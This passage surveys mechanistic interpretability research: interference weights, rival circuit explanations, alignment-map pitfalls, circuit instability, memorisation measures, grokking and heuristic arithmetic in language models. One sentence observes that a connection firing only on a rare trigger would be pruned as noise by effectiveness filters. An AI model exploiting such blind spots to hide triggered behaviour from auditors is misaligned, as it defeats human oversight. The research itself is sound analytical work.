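If only feature 1 is active, the network first reconstructs the input as (1, −0.5, −0.5). A final step sets negative numbers to zero, giving (1, 0, 0), which is correct. If features 1 and 2 are both active, the result is (0.5, 0.5, 0), so each comes back at half strength. *Toy Models of Superposition* calls this error "interference". It adds little to the total error if features are rarely active together. But someone who read the table as a circuit diagram would conclude that each feature suppresses the others, although the task was only to reproduce the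 input.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) give two ways to define which connections are interference in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal Anthropic note whose results they call very preliminary. One compares the network's weights with those of an ideal network that has room for every feature, and treats the difference as interference. In the example, the ideal table has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so all six entries of −0.5 are interference. The other definition removes one connection at a time and counts it as functional if the loss rises. Removing any of the −0.5 entries never makes the output less accurate, so the two definitions agree here.

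A third check is to train the network again. Olah and colleagues trained two toy networks, each with 100 features in 20 dimensions, from different random starting points. The functional connections were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference in one was unrelated to the interference in the other, as we would expect if it were accidental. Retraining a large model takes a lot of compute, and genuine circuits can also differ between training runs.

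In a more complicated toy network, functional and interfering connections overlap in size, so the much easier method of ignoring all small weights fails. The exact definitions are also impractical for large models, because they apply to every pair of features, and 10 million features form 100 trillion pairs. Olah and colleagues therefore looked at signs of a functional connection that are easier to compute, such as the average size of its effect or how often it has any effect.

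### Interference in a real language model

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found the same problem in a one-layer transformer trained on English text and code. The model can complete "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E". But the strongest direct connection from the token "IN" is to the output "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so this connection can only make predictions worse. It persists because other parts of the model outweigh it.

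The researchers score each connection by its effectiveness, which is how much it changes the output probabilities on real text, and its helpfulness, which is how much the loss rises without it. The connection from "IN" to "utions" is harmful and about a thousand times less effective than the strongest connections from the same token. Ranking by effectiveness moves it far down the list and brings the connection to "E" to second place.

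Large weights can also mislead when their effects cancel. One feature is active on line breaks in computer code, but its largest positive inputs come from positions in the text. A second path nearly cancels these inputs, so a researcher who looked at them alone might wrongly conclude that the feature counts positions. The more effective connections are attention to nearby code-like words, which provides the main signal, and direct negative connections, which keep the feature from responding to other blank spaces.

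Effectiveness works well as a rough filter. Removing the least effective 70 per cent of connections raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, compared with a loss of about 3.3 nats at the end of training. The most effective connections were overwhelmingly helpful, but helpful and harmful ones were mixed together in the middle of the range. The filter also leaves many connections to examine. There are about 331 million connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs, compared with 2.9 million weights in the original model. In a random sample, nearly half were helpful on average. The sample also suggests that about 2.4 per cent of connections provide 90 per cent of the total benefit, but that is still about 8 million connections for a one-layer model. Turner and colleagues suspect that a simpler circuit will require a better set of features, not just the removal of interference.

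In the digit example, these checks could separate a weak shortcut from an accident of the weights. If the model learned to link 7 with "yes" from a quiz book, removing the connection should raise the loss on text like that book, and a model retrained on the same data would probably learn the link again. If the push comes from interference, neither should happen. But the tester has to include the quiz book in the text she uses to measure the loss, because on other text the shortcut would look as useless as interference. A connection that works only when a rare trigger appears would also look useless on ordinary text, and a filter based on such text would remove it from the diagram as noise.

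## Can several incompatible explanations pass the same tests?

Suppose the tester proposes a circuit for the "yes" answers that passes every test she tries. A colleague may then propose a different circuit that also passes them all. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data and the model's assumptions together allow only one set of values for its parameters. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to networks, where explanations are identifiable if only one of them meets a fixed set of standards. In the paper's sense, two explanations are incompatible if they cover the same behaviour at the same level of detail but give different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

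Rival explanations can arise from underspecification, where the evidence fits several explanations but not all of them are true. A tester who has compared only 7s with 8s can't tell neurons that detect a 7 from neurons that detect any odd digit, but a question containing a 9 would distinguish them. They can also arise from overdetermination, where the network contains several causes that are each sufficient, like the two parts of the OR circuit. Explanations that name different causes can then both be correct, and no experiment will eliminate either.

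### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues wanted to find out how common rival explanations are, so they trained networks small enough that they could check every candidate. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

Researchers ran every possible circuit in a network with six hidden neurons by itself, with all other neurons and connections removed, and 85 circuits got every answer right. They then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. A reading was valid if the neuron's activations separated the cases where the gate gives 0 from those where it gives 1. Each circuit had about 536 valid readings on average, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations of the same network.

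The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that carry it out. They tried two algorithms:

- (A OR B) AND (A NAND B), where NAND is 1 unless both inputs are 1
- (NOT A AND B) OR (A AND NOT B)

The test for a match is an interchange intervention. The researchers pick a step of the algorithm, such as A OR B, and the neurons that supposedly carry it out. They patch those neurons' activations from one input, the source, into a run on another input, the base. They make the same swap in the algorithm and compare the two outputs. The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is

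IIA = (pairs of base and source for which the outputs match) / (all pairs).

XOR has four inputs, so there are 16 base-source pairs. Suppose the base is (0, 0) and the source is (1, 1). If we copy the value of A OR B from the source, it changes from 0 to 1, while A NAND B keeps its base value of 1, so the first algorithm now outputs 1. The network matches only if it also outputs 1, although it outputs 0 for both inputs in an ordinary run. Under the second algorithm, the output stays 0, because both of its inner steps are 0 for both inputs.

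A perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1 means that every swap has the effect the algorithm predicts. A different algorithm can also score 1 on the same network, because the two algorithms make predictions about different steps, and researchers can match those steps to different neurons. Méloux and colleagues found 159 perfect mappings in one network, including some for each algorithm.

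Some of these rival explanations differ only in notation. The researchers tested 56 formulas on another XOR network, and four had perfect mappings. One was (A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B). Another was NOT ((A AND B) OR NOT (A OR B)), which matched the same neurons with 0 and 1 swapped, so the two are one explanation written differently. Explanations differ more substantially in where they locate the steps, since either of two neurons could serve as A OR B.

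Four inputs also provide very little evidence for choosing between explanations, but a larger network has more candidates. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once lowered the number, but only up to about four gates. In the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the researchers still found 3,209 circuits that worked.

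### When the map does the computing

The XOR experiment matched steps to neurons. In larger networks, features often lie along other directions, so researchers first apply an alignment map, an invertible function that rewrites a layer's activations as new variables. They swap some of these variables and convert the result back into activations. DAS, the method in the dispute about dormant paths, uses a linear map that in effect rotates the space. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked what happens if the map can be any invertible function.

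They proved that any algorithm for a task then matches any network that performs the task, with a perfect IIA. The proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a list, even if it is infinite, as texts do.
- Every layer has different activations for different inputs.
- For every possible output, each layer has some activations that would produce it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
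- The network performs the task correctly.

If every input produces different activations, the activations identify the input. An unrestricted map can then convert them into whatever value the algorithm needs at that step, and can convert the result of a swap into activations that lead to the required output. In that case, the map does the computation that the explanation attributes to the network.

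Unlike the theorem, the experiments also covered networks that could not do their task. In one task, a small network had to decide whether two pairs of inputs matched, meaning that the inputs were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. With a powerful non-linear map, Sutter and colleagues reached an IIA of over 80 per cent on this network with random weights. For the indirect-object task, they used an algorithm whose single inner step records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. This algorithm perfectly matched Pythia models with random weights at every size from 31 million to 410 million weights. Even after training, only the models with 160 million weights or more could do the task.

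Researchers can make the claim less trivial by allowing only linear maps. In the largest of these Pythia models, the IIA of linear maps rose during training roughly in step with the model's accuracy, while the most powerful map scored close to 100 per cent from the start. But linear maps are only appropriate if the network stores the information linearly, and there is good evidence that networks store some features in other ways. Linear maps also aren't a complete safeguard, since Makelov and colleagues found an effective direction in a layer with random weights.

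Another option is to report how the IIA rises as the map becomes more complex, though nobody has a principled way to weigh one against the other. Testing the map on new kinds of input is probably more useful, because it requires no theory of how networks store information. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, the IIA was low. If the map had captured how the model represents the order of names, it should have worked for any names.

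### How much circuits change between analyses

Researchers can't list every explanation of a language model, but they can repeat an analysis and see whether they get the same circuit. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) treat a connection's importance as the average effect of patching it across all relevant inputs. Researchers estimate this average from a sample of inputs, then use a selection rule, such as a cut-off, to decide which connections to keep. If a connection's estimated importance is close to the cut-off, a small error can therefore change the circuit.

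Researchers studied three tasks (identifying indirect objects, greater-than comparisons and subject-verb agreement) in GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-1B and a version of Llama trained to follow instructions. They used fast methods that estimate patching effects from gradients. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. For example, two circuits of 100 connections that share 72 have an index of 72/128, or about 0.56.

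| What changed | Mean Jaccard index |
|---|---|
| Examples, drawn again from the same dataset (bootstrap) | 0.561 |
| Dataset, replaced with a new one of the same kind | 0.790 |
| Wording of the prompts | 0.799 |

A bootstrap sample draws examples with replacement, so it repeats some and leaves out about a third. It contains less information than a new dataset of the same size, which may be why its index is the lowest.

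Changing the analysis settings could have a much larger effect. On the greater-than task in the instruction-trained Llama, two combinations of settings produced circuits of 28 and 10 connections, with only three in common (a Jaccard index of 0.086). Each circuit gave a different answer from the full model on about 20 per cent of examples, so neither was clearly the better explanation. On the indirect-object task, two circuits shared only one of their 14 distinct connections (0.071), but both disagreed with the model on more than two thirds of examples, so their small overlap does not show that there are several good explanations.

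Méloux and colleagues point out that this instability is consistent with non-identifiability but does not prove it, because larger samples and better estimates might reduce the instability. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean index under bootstrap resampling is above 0.8.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, examined what such differences would mean for an auditor. The study varied seven settings together on GPT-2 Small's indirect-object task, and a program turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. Of 15,840 combinations of settings, 7,561 produced a circuit. Pairs of these circuits led to different statements 73 per cent of the time. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the next most common attributed it to late layers.

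The median pair of circuits shared only 4 per cent of their connections, but much of this low overlap is due to differences in size. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections, and a circuit of 10 can't overlap by more than 0.1 per cent with one of 10,000. Among circuits of the same size, the layers named in the statement differed 27 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for random circuits. The method therefore finds something real about the model, but two competent auditors could still easily contradict each other.

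### What researchers can do about rivals

Méloux and colleagues consider whether a single explanation is necessary. Someone who wants to predict or control a model could accept any explanation that lets her do so. Similarly, physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions for every possible experiment. Two circuits, however, may match only on the experiments that someone has run.

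Preferring simpler explanations rules out some candidates, such as XOR formulas with a redundant step. But it gives no basis for choosing between two neurons that would do the same job, and more than one explanation remained in the small networks. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

Researchers can also look for agreement between methods, samples or separately trained networks. *Certified Circuits* (2026) aims to guarantee that a circuit stays stable when the examples change. A stable result can still be wrong if the method makes the same error every time. It may also be too coarse to be useful. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole components, such as MLP blocks, were consistent across examples but also similar across tasks. Circuits made of individual neurons were task-specific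 but inconsistent across examples.

Retraining the network can also help rule out coincidences in the weights, as it did with interference. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) argues that two circuits that do the same job in different models are more convincingly the same if they also develop similarly during training.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want researchers to state the assumptions under which their evidence would support one causal explanation. For activation patching, these include that the circuit contains every relevant path, that patching does not activate a dormant one and that the chosen score captures the behaviour. A large patching effect does not confirm any of them. Under their proposal, a paper would:

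1. say in its abstract whether it makes a causal claim,
2. name the strategy that supports the claim,
3. list the assumptions in a numbered section,
4. give a test, a sensitivity analysis or a possible refutation for each main assumption, and
5. explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed.

Economists already have a similar norm. Lin and Liu examined ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section devoted to such assumptions, though six discussed some of them. They also report finding no such section in a set of 30 papers, but the people who classified those papers read only abstracts and basic details, so they were unlikely to notice one. The proposal doesn't depend on these counts. It would not eliminate any rival explanation by itself, and Lin and Liu accept that the sections could become boilerplate, but other researchers can see from a stated assumption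 which experiment to try next.

### Coincidences and partial descriptions

A rival circuit may be part of the real mechanism rather than a coincidence, because more than one part of a mechanism can be enough to produce the behavior. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied questions that take two steps, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and from Simba to Scar. In three language models, Yavuz selected 12 neurons for each question and patched in their activations from a question about the first step alone. This usually changed the model's preferred answer to the first-step answer, such as from "Scar" to "Simba". For the 28 combinations of model and question where it did, Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 combinations, two groups with no neurons in common could each change the answer.

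The effects of the neurons mostly added up, so these groups may be parts of one mechanism rather than separate causes. If each of twelve neurons contributes one point and four points are enough to change the answer, any four neurons can change it. An explanation that names one group is then true but incomplete. This would also explain why separate groups were more common when the model was less confident and a smaller effect could change its answer (13 of 15 cases, compared with 4 of 13 when it was more confident), though Yavuz chose the dividing line between less and more confident cases after seeing some of the results.

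Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, reached a similar conclusion about whole circuits. They extracted 75 circuits for copying a repeated sequence from five Pythia models, using rare words for some circuits and common words for others. The circuits had different connections, but those found only in circuits for one frequency range helped with the other ranges 81 to 97 per cent as much as with their own. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most conditions were enough to achieve at least 99 per cent of the circuits' accuracy. The same tests also detected the difference in small transformers trained to use two different rules. This is good evidence that the copying circuits were different samples of one mechanism.

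Mahale's circuits were not interchangeable in this way. Even at sizes where they were about 95 per cent accurate, their errors overlapped little more than chance would predict. The results don't necessarily conflict, because the studies used different tasks and Mahale combined very different settings. But they show that researchers need to compare circuits' behaviour as well as their connections.

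In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) make the most ambitious claim, that a model can perform one task through many distinct mechanisms, all active in ordinary runs. They searched GPT-2 for circuits that overlapped as little as possible. Two of these, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name in every indirect-object sentence when all other connections were set to zero. The two circuits shared 96 connections, while two random circuits of the same sizes would share about 46.

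Removing either circuit reduced the network's accuracy to about 46 per cent, roughly what guessing between two names would give. If the circuits were two separate sufficient causes, removing one should have left the other working. The small overlap between them may therefore matter a great deal. In a set of 20 such circuits, only 11 connections appeared in all of them, but those 11 alone were more than 90 per cent accurate. When Chen and colleagues excluded three of the 11 from the search, they found no good circuit for the whole task, but found good ones for each order of names separately.

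Their theory also suggests how a circuit could succeed by coincidence. It treats the output as approximately a sum of contributions from many connections. A set of 40 connections has about a trillion subsets, and many of them will have almost the same sum and give the same answer. A search for accurate subsets can find one whose contributions happen to add up correctly, much as the search through 4,096 patterns could find an unbroken run of "yes" answers.

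The smallest circuit in the study, which has three connections on a single path through one attention head, may be an example. It is 86.7 per cent accurate by itself. The head is one of the negative name movers in the circuit of Wang and colleagues, which lower the scores of the names they attend to. With its other inputs set to zero, nothing directs the head's attention to particular words, so it probably attends to all of them about equally. It would then lower the score of the repeated name twice and that of the correct name once, leaving the correct name ahead. In an ordinary run, the same head makes GPT-2 less likely to choose the correct name. If this is right, the three connections can solve the task, but GPT-2 solves it in a different way.

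The tester and her colleague can check for this by testing their circuits inside the working network. If each circuit is enough to cause the "yes" answers on its own, the model should keep giving them when either circuit is removed and stop when both are. If a circuit produces "yes" only when the rest of the network is switched off, that result is not evidence about the model's ordinary behaviour.

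## Is memorised behaviour a mechanism or an accident?

Suppose one of the tester's twelve questions is "Did Ada Finch win heat 7?", and the model outputs "yes" because its training text included a report of that swimming race. The answer can't be inferred from general knowledge. It has a cause in the weights, since training adjusted them to fit the report, and the right edit to the weights would remove it. But the answer doesn't help the tester predict the model's output for a question about heat 8, or for any other question with a 7.

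| | General rule | Stored example | Accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions of the same kind | The pattern continues | No prediction | The pattern breaks down |
| Retraining without this one example | Almost no change | The model loses the answer | No consistent change |
| Editing the weights responsible | Many answers change | One answer changes | No edit is specific to the pattern |

A stored example has two of the four marks of a mechanism. It responds to intervention, and a comparison model that was not trained on the example lacks it. But it does not extend to new inputs, and no description of it is shorter than the example. It is therefore a mechanism that covers only one case. If a model has stored twelve answers that all happen to be "yes", their agreement is still an accident of the inputs.

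### Why networks memorise

Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017 that deep networks can fit random labels, which they can only do by memorising them. Perfect accuracy on the training data is therefore no evidence that a network has learned a rule. The result also led researchers to ask why a network that could memorise all its training data often learns the rule when there is one, and they are still working on that question.

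Vitaly Feldman argued in 2020 that some memorisation may be necessary for good performance on new data. Many datasets have a long tail, with a few common types of case and many rare ones. Suppose a tenth of the photographs used to train a bird classifier show species that appear only once. Such species will probably make up a noticeable share of new photographs too. One picture isn't enough to establish which features define the species, or even whether the label is correct. The network's best option is to store the picture with its label and give the same label to any new bird that looks very similar. A network that didn't do this would avoid learning some wrong labels but would fail on many rare species. In this case a stored example helps slightly with new cases, so the line between storage and a very narrow rule isn't sharp.

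### Training with and without an example

Feldman also proposed a way to measure the memorisation of labels, which Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, adapted to text. The counterfactual memorisation of an example x is

mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x) | x ∈ S] − E[M(A(S), x) | x ∉ S],

where S is a random part of the training data, A(S) is the model that results from training on it, and M is that model's accuracy on x. The first term is the expected accuracy of models that saw x, and the second is that of models that didn't.

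Suppose the tester could train 400 models, each on a random quarter of the text. The report of Ada Finch's race would be in the training text of about 100 models and missing from that of the other 300. If 96 of the 100 answer correctly and 150 of the 300 guess correctly, the score is 0.96 − 0.50 = 0.46. For "Is 17 a prime number?", the figures might be 95 of 100 and 282 of 300, which gives 0.95 − 0.94 = 0.01. Training on that particular question makes little difference, because the models can get the answer from other text.

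Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models on random quarters of each of three text collections and measured how often each model predicted the next token correctly. They scored each text by how much more accurate the models trained on it were than the models that were not. Among news articles, an announcement in capital letters scored 0.65, a soup recipe 0.58, a report about a suspended student 0.28 and an automated notice about share options 0.04. The models correctly predicted 47.6 per cent of tokens in news articles from their training data and 31.1 per cent in new articles, so the average score must have been roughly 0.165.

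A low score does not always mean that a model has learned a rule. Some garbled documents scored low because even the models that trained on them couldn't predict them. Repeated text also scores low, since removing one copy makes little difference when others remain. If fifty websites carried the race report, nearly all of the tester's 400 models would see a copy, and the score would be close to zero even if every correct answer was memorised. To detect that memorisation, the tester would have to remove all fifty copies at once. Zhang and colleagues wanted repeated text to score low because they were looking for rare details rather than familiar phrases.

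### How many bits a network can store

Training a large language model 400 times is impractical, so a more common test gives a model the beginning of a training passage and checks whether it produces the rest. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, object that a model can also produce text it never stored, such as the answer to a sum it has never seen. When they trained models on large sets of text without duplicates, the models completed training passages and unseen passages at nearly the same rate, so the successful completions there came from generalisation rather than memorisation.

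Morris and colleagues measure memorisation by compression instead. A model that assigns probability p to a text can encode it in about −log₂ p bits. Their measure compares the trained model θ̂ with a reference model θ, which knows the general patterns in such text:

memorised bits = H(x | θ) − H(x | θ, θ̂).

The first term is the length of x when only the reference model is available, and the second is its length when the trained model is available too. If the race report takes 100 bits with the reference model alone and 30 with both, the trained model has memorised 70 bits. If the answer to a simple sum takes 2 bits either way, the trained model has memorised none.

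Morris and colleagues measured models' total capacity for memorisation by training them on random strings, which left no patterns to generalise from. Each string had 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so a string carries 704, and a model can compress it only by memorising it. They trained models with the GPT-2 architecture on larger and larger sets of strings until the number of memorised bits stopped rising. Capacity was about 3.6 bits per weight. One model with 6.86 million weights memorised about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 strings. Storing each weight with 32 bits of precision instead of 16 raised average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so most of the extra precision did not go into memorisation.

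The figure is a lower bound, because training may not find the best way to store the data, and it depends on the setup. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) applies a similar measure to adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a finished model, and reports a lower bound of 2.00 bits per weight for one of them. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, found 0.785 bits per weight in small transformers that had to store only labels. Even at that rate, a model with a billion weights has room for many millions of short facts, so the tester can't rule out memorisation of any one answer on the ground that the model lacks space.

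### Memorisation and the shape of the loss

Capacity measures how much a network stores but not where. Researchers can look for stored examples in the weights by changing the weights slightly and measuring how the loss responds. The loss has high curvature in a direction if it bends upwards steeply as the weights move that way. Earlier studies found high curvature around single memorised examples, probably because a network reproduces such an example only if some weights are set precisely. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, found that this relationship reversed when they averaged over many examples.

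A direction used to memorise one example can have high curvature for that example but low curvature on average. Suppose each of 1,000 memorised examples depends on its own direction, with a curvature of 100 for that example and 0 for the rest. The average curvature in each of these directions is 0.1. A direction that every example uses, with a curvature of 5 each time, has an average of 5. Each memorising direction therefore has twenty times the curvature of the shared one for its own example, but a fiftieth of it on average.

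The full curvature of a matrix with a million weights would fill a table of a trillion numbers, so Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC. For each weight matrix W, they recorded the activations a that enter it and the gradients g at its output, which measure how the loss would respond to small changes there. From about 20 million tokens they computed two much smaller tables, A = E[aaᵀ] and G = E[ggᵀ]. Let v_j be the eigenvectors of A, with eigenvalues μ_j, and u_i those of G, with eigenvalues λ_i. (An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix only stretches, and its eigenvalue is the amount of stretching.) The weight matrix is then a sum of simple components,

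W = Σ C_ij u_i v_jᵀ, where C_ij = u_iᵀ W v_j,

and the estimated curvature for each component is λ_i μ_j.

In OLMo-2 7B, an open language model, activation at the input to the MLP in layer 22 was 23.1 per cent higher for memorised passages than for other text along the flattest half of the directions. Along the sharpest tenth, it was 26 per cent higher for the other text.

Merullo and colleagues then edited three MLP layers, keeping the sharpest components that together made up 60 per cent of the total curvature and deleting the rest. To test recitation, they gave the model 64 tokens of a memorised training passage and checked whether it produced the next 48 exactly. They also tested the model on the last eight tokens of well-known historical quotations. The table compares this edit with two alternatives. The SVD edit deletes the weakest components of the weight matrix without using any data,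 and BalancedSubnet learns which weights to remove from a set of passages to forget. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| | Unedited | Curvature edit | SVD edit | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training passages recited | 99.9% | 3.4% | 3.0% | 6.0% |
| Quotations recited | 99.9% | 16.1% | 17.5% | 60.0% |
| Perplexity | 19.04 | 22.84 | 22.49 | 23.59 |

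Both edits that delete components generalised to the quotations much better than BalancedSubnet. But the SVD edit did about as well as the curvature edit, so these figures do not show that curvature in particular identifies memorised text. The weakest components of the matrices may be mostly the same as the flattest ones.

An experiment with images gives the curvature account more support. Merullo and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs, a tenth of which had random labels. It gave the random label for 81.6 per cent of those photographs and the true one for 10.5 per cent. After the curvature edit, it gave the random label for 3.5 per cent and the true one for 66.5 per cent, compared with 58.9 per cent after an SVD edit. Its accuracy on new photographs also rose, from 67.0 to 71.7 per cent. The network had evidently learned to recognise many of the mislabelled objects, but stored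 exceptions were overriding that ability. A network can therefore hold both a stored example and a general rule for the same input, and deleting the example can allow the rule to determine the output.

In the language model, the edit did not affect all abilities equally.

| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
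| Facts from the model's own memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The edit reduced accuracy most on rarer kinds of facts. Accuracy on company chief executives fell by 78 per cent, while accuracy on the largest cities of countries hardly changed. On one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same steps as before but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

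The model may have memorised its arithmetic, or the edit may have slightly damaged a general method for adding. Arithmetic needs exact values, so a small amount of damage could spoil that method while leaving looser reasoning intact. Merullo and colleagues consider both explanations and do not choose between them. They also do not claim that the edit removes memories completely, since suppressed text often returns after further training.

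### A rule that replaces stored answers

In some small networks, researchers can watch a rule replace memorised examples during training. Power and colleagues found that a network can fit its training data perfectly, fail on new data for a long time afterwards, and then suddenly succeed. They called this grokking.

The best-understood case is modular addition, which works like a clock, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add on a clock with 113 hours. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. The model soon got every training pair right, but learned to add new pairs only after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data.

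By then, the network had learned a method based on rotations:

1. It represents each number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), a point on a circle, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k. It does the same for b.
2. It combines them with the identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and a similar one for the sine. This adds the two rotations.
3. For each possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which has its highest value, 1, when c is correct.
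4. It adds up the results for five values of k, which were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 in the main network.

It needs several values of k because, with only one, some wrong answers score almost as high as the correct one. With k = 14, for example, an answer that is too high by 8 scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer. If all five values count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and that wrong answer scores about 1.4.

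Nanda and colleagues checked this account by ablation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output greatly increased the loss. Removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70 per cent. This is unusually strong evidence for a mechanism, because the researchers can write down the rule, find its steps in the weights and show that the rest of the output only adds noise.

They then applied the same ablations to the network at earlier points in training. Without the five frequencies, the network has to rely on what it has memorised, so its loss on the training pairs shows how much of its performance comes from memorisation.

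| Phase | Epochs | Loss on new pairs | Loss on training pairs without the five frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | High | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Falls sharply | Levels off |

During circuit formation, the network kept giving the same correct answers to the training pairs, but their cause gradually shifted from storage to the rule, which accuracy alone could not have shown. On new pairs, the stored answers still interfered, and the network succeeded only once training had removed them. Measuring this shift requires knowing the final frequencies, so it can only be done in hindsight. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that researchers typically derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages of training.

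### Why the rule wins

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain the change by the cost of each solution. Networks that grok usually train with weight decay, a penalty for large weights:

total loss = loss on the data + (α/2)‖θ‖²,

where ‖θ‖, the weight norm, measures the overall size of the weights and α sets the strength of the penalty. A circuit is efficient if it can produce confident answers with small weights. A memorising circuit has to store each new example, so it becomes less efficient as the training set grows. The rule already covers new examples, so its efficiency stays the same. Above some critical size of training set, the rule is therefore cheaper. If the network also learns the rule more slowly than it memorises, the result is grokking.

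Varma and colleagues tested several predictions of this account. As predicted, networks that purely memorised, which they obtained by training on random labels, needed larger weights for the same confidence when they had more examples to store, while networks that used the rule did not. The account also implies that a network should lose the rule if its training set shrinks below the critical size. When they took networks that had learned modular addition perfectly and continued training them on a small part of the same data, accuracy on the other pairs fell to almost zero, an effect they called ungrokking. As predicted, the fall occurred at the same training set size whatever the strength of weight decay. They also looked for networks near the critical size that would end up with a mixture of both solutions, and found clear partial generalisation in at least 6 of 200 runs.

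Ungrokking matters to anyone who relies on a mechanism researchers have identified, because further training can replace that mechanism with memorised answers even if the training data contain nothing new.

The weakness of the account is its dependence on weight decay, since networks sometimes grok without it. Varma and colleagues suggest that training itself may also favour efficient circuits. Research since then has given mixed results:

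- In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026), the weight norm was lower at generalisation than at memorisation in all 14 runs with a clear delay. Networks whose norm fell faster grokked sooner.
- *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) reports an intervention that held the norm at chosen values throughout training. The norm determined how long grokking took, but no particular value was necessary for it.
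- *When Data Falls Short* (2025) describes networks that grokked addition and subtraction without weight decay while their weight norm kept rising.

The last result shows that grokking does not require a falling norm. It less clearly refutes the efficiency claim, which is about the weight size needed for a given level of confidence. Without a weight penalty, a network can increase both its weight size and its confidence. But something other than weight decay must then favour the rule, and the efficiency account does not yet explain exactly what. The intervention on the norm is the most informative of the three results, because the other two are only observations of how the norm changes.

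Song and Ye tested the other part of the explanation, the difference in speed. They trained small transformers of many sizes on modular division, and measured how long each size took to learn the task and how long it took to memorise random labels with the same number of bits. Small networks learned the rule faster than they could memorise, and generalised without delay, even when they had enough capacity to store all the answers. Larger networks memorised first and grokked later. Across ten versions of the task, the size at which the two times were equal had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the size at which grokking became consistent. However, grokking began at sizes about a third smaller than the size at which the times were equal.

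They also predicted that with a clock of more than about 168 hours, no size of network would grok consistently. This was only roughly right, since some sizes still did at 173, 181 and 191 hours, though none did at 193, 197 or 199. Morris and colleagues had found that language models began to generalise when their training text exceeded their capacity, perhaps because they could no longer store passages separately. Song and Ye's small networks learned the rule while they still had space left, because it was quicker, so a shortage of space is not the only reason to learn a rule.

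### A bag of heuristics

A network can do modular addition by learning a single rule or by memorising the answers. Ordinary language models may do arithmetic in neither of these ways. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how four language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". In Llama3-8B, they found a circuit with an average faithfulness of 0.96 across addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. In the middle and later layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough for good performance on each operation.

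Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. One is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to different patterns, such as the first number being even. Several patterns together can give the answer, though no single one does. For 226 − 68, one neuron might add a point to every number from 150 to 180, another to every number from 130 to 165, and a third to every number that ends in 8. Only 158, the correct answer, would get three points.

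Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics. Each heuristic is more general than a stored sum, since it applies to problems the model has never seen, but much narrower than a method for subtracting. A program classified 91 per cent of the most important neurons as heuristics of some kind. That figure is only moderate evidence, because a neuron counted if its activity overlapped enough with any one of many candidate patterns, and the researchers chose the types of pattern after looking at neurons.

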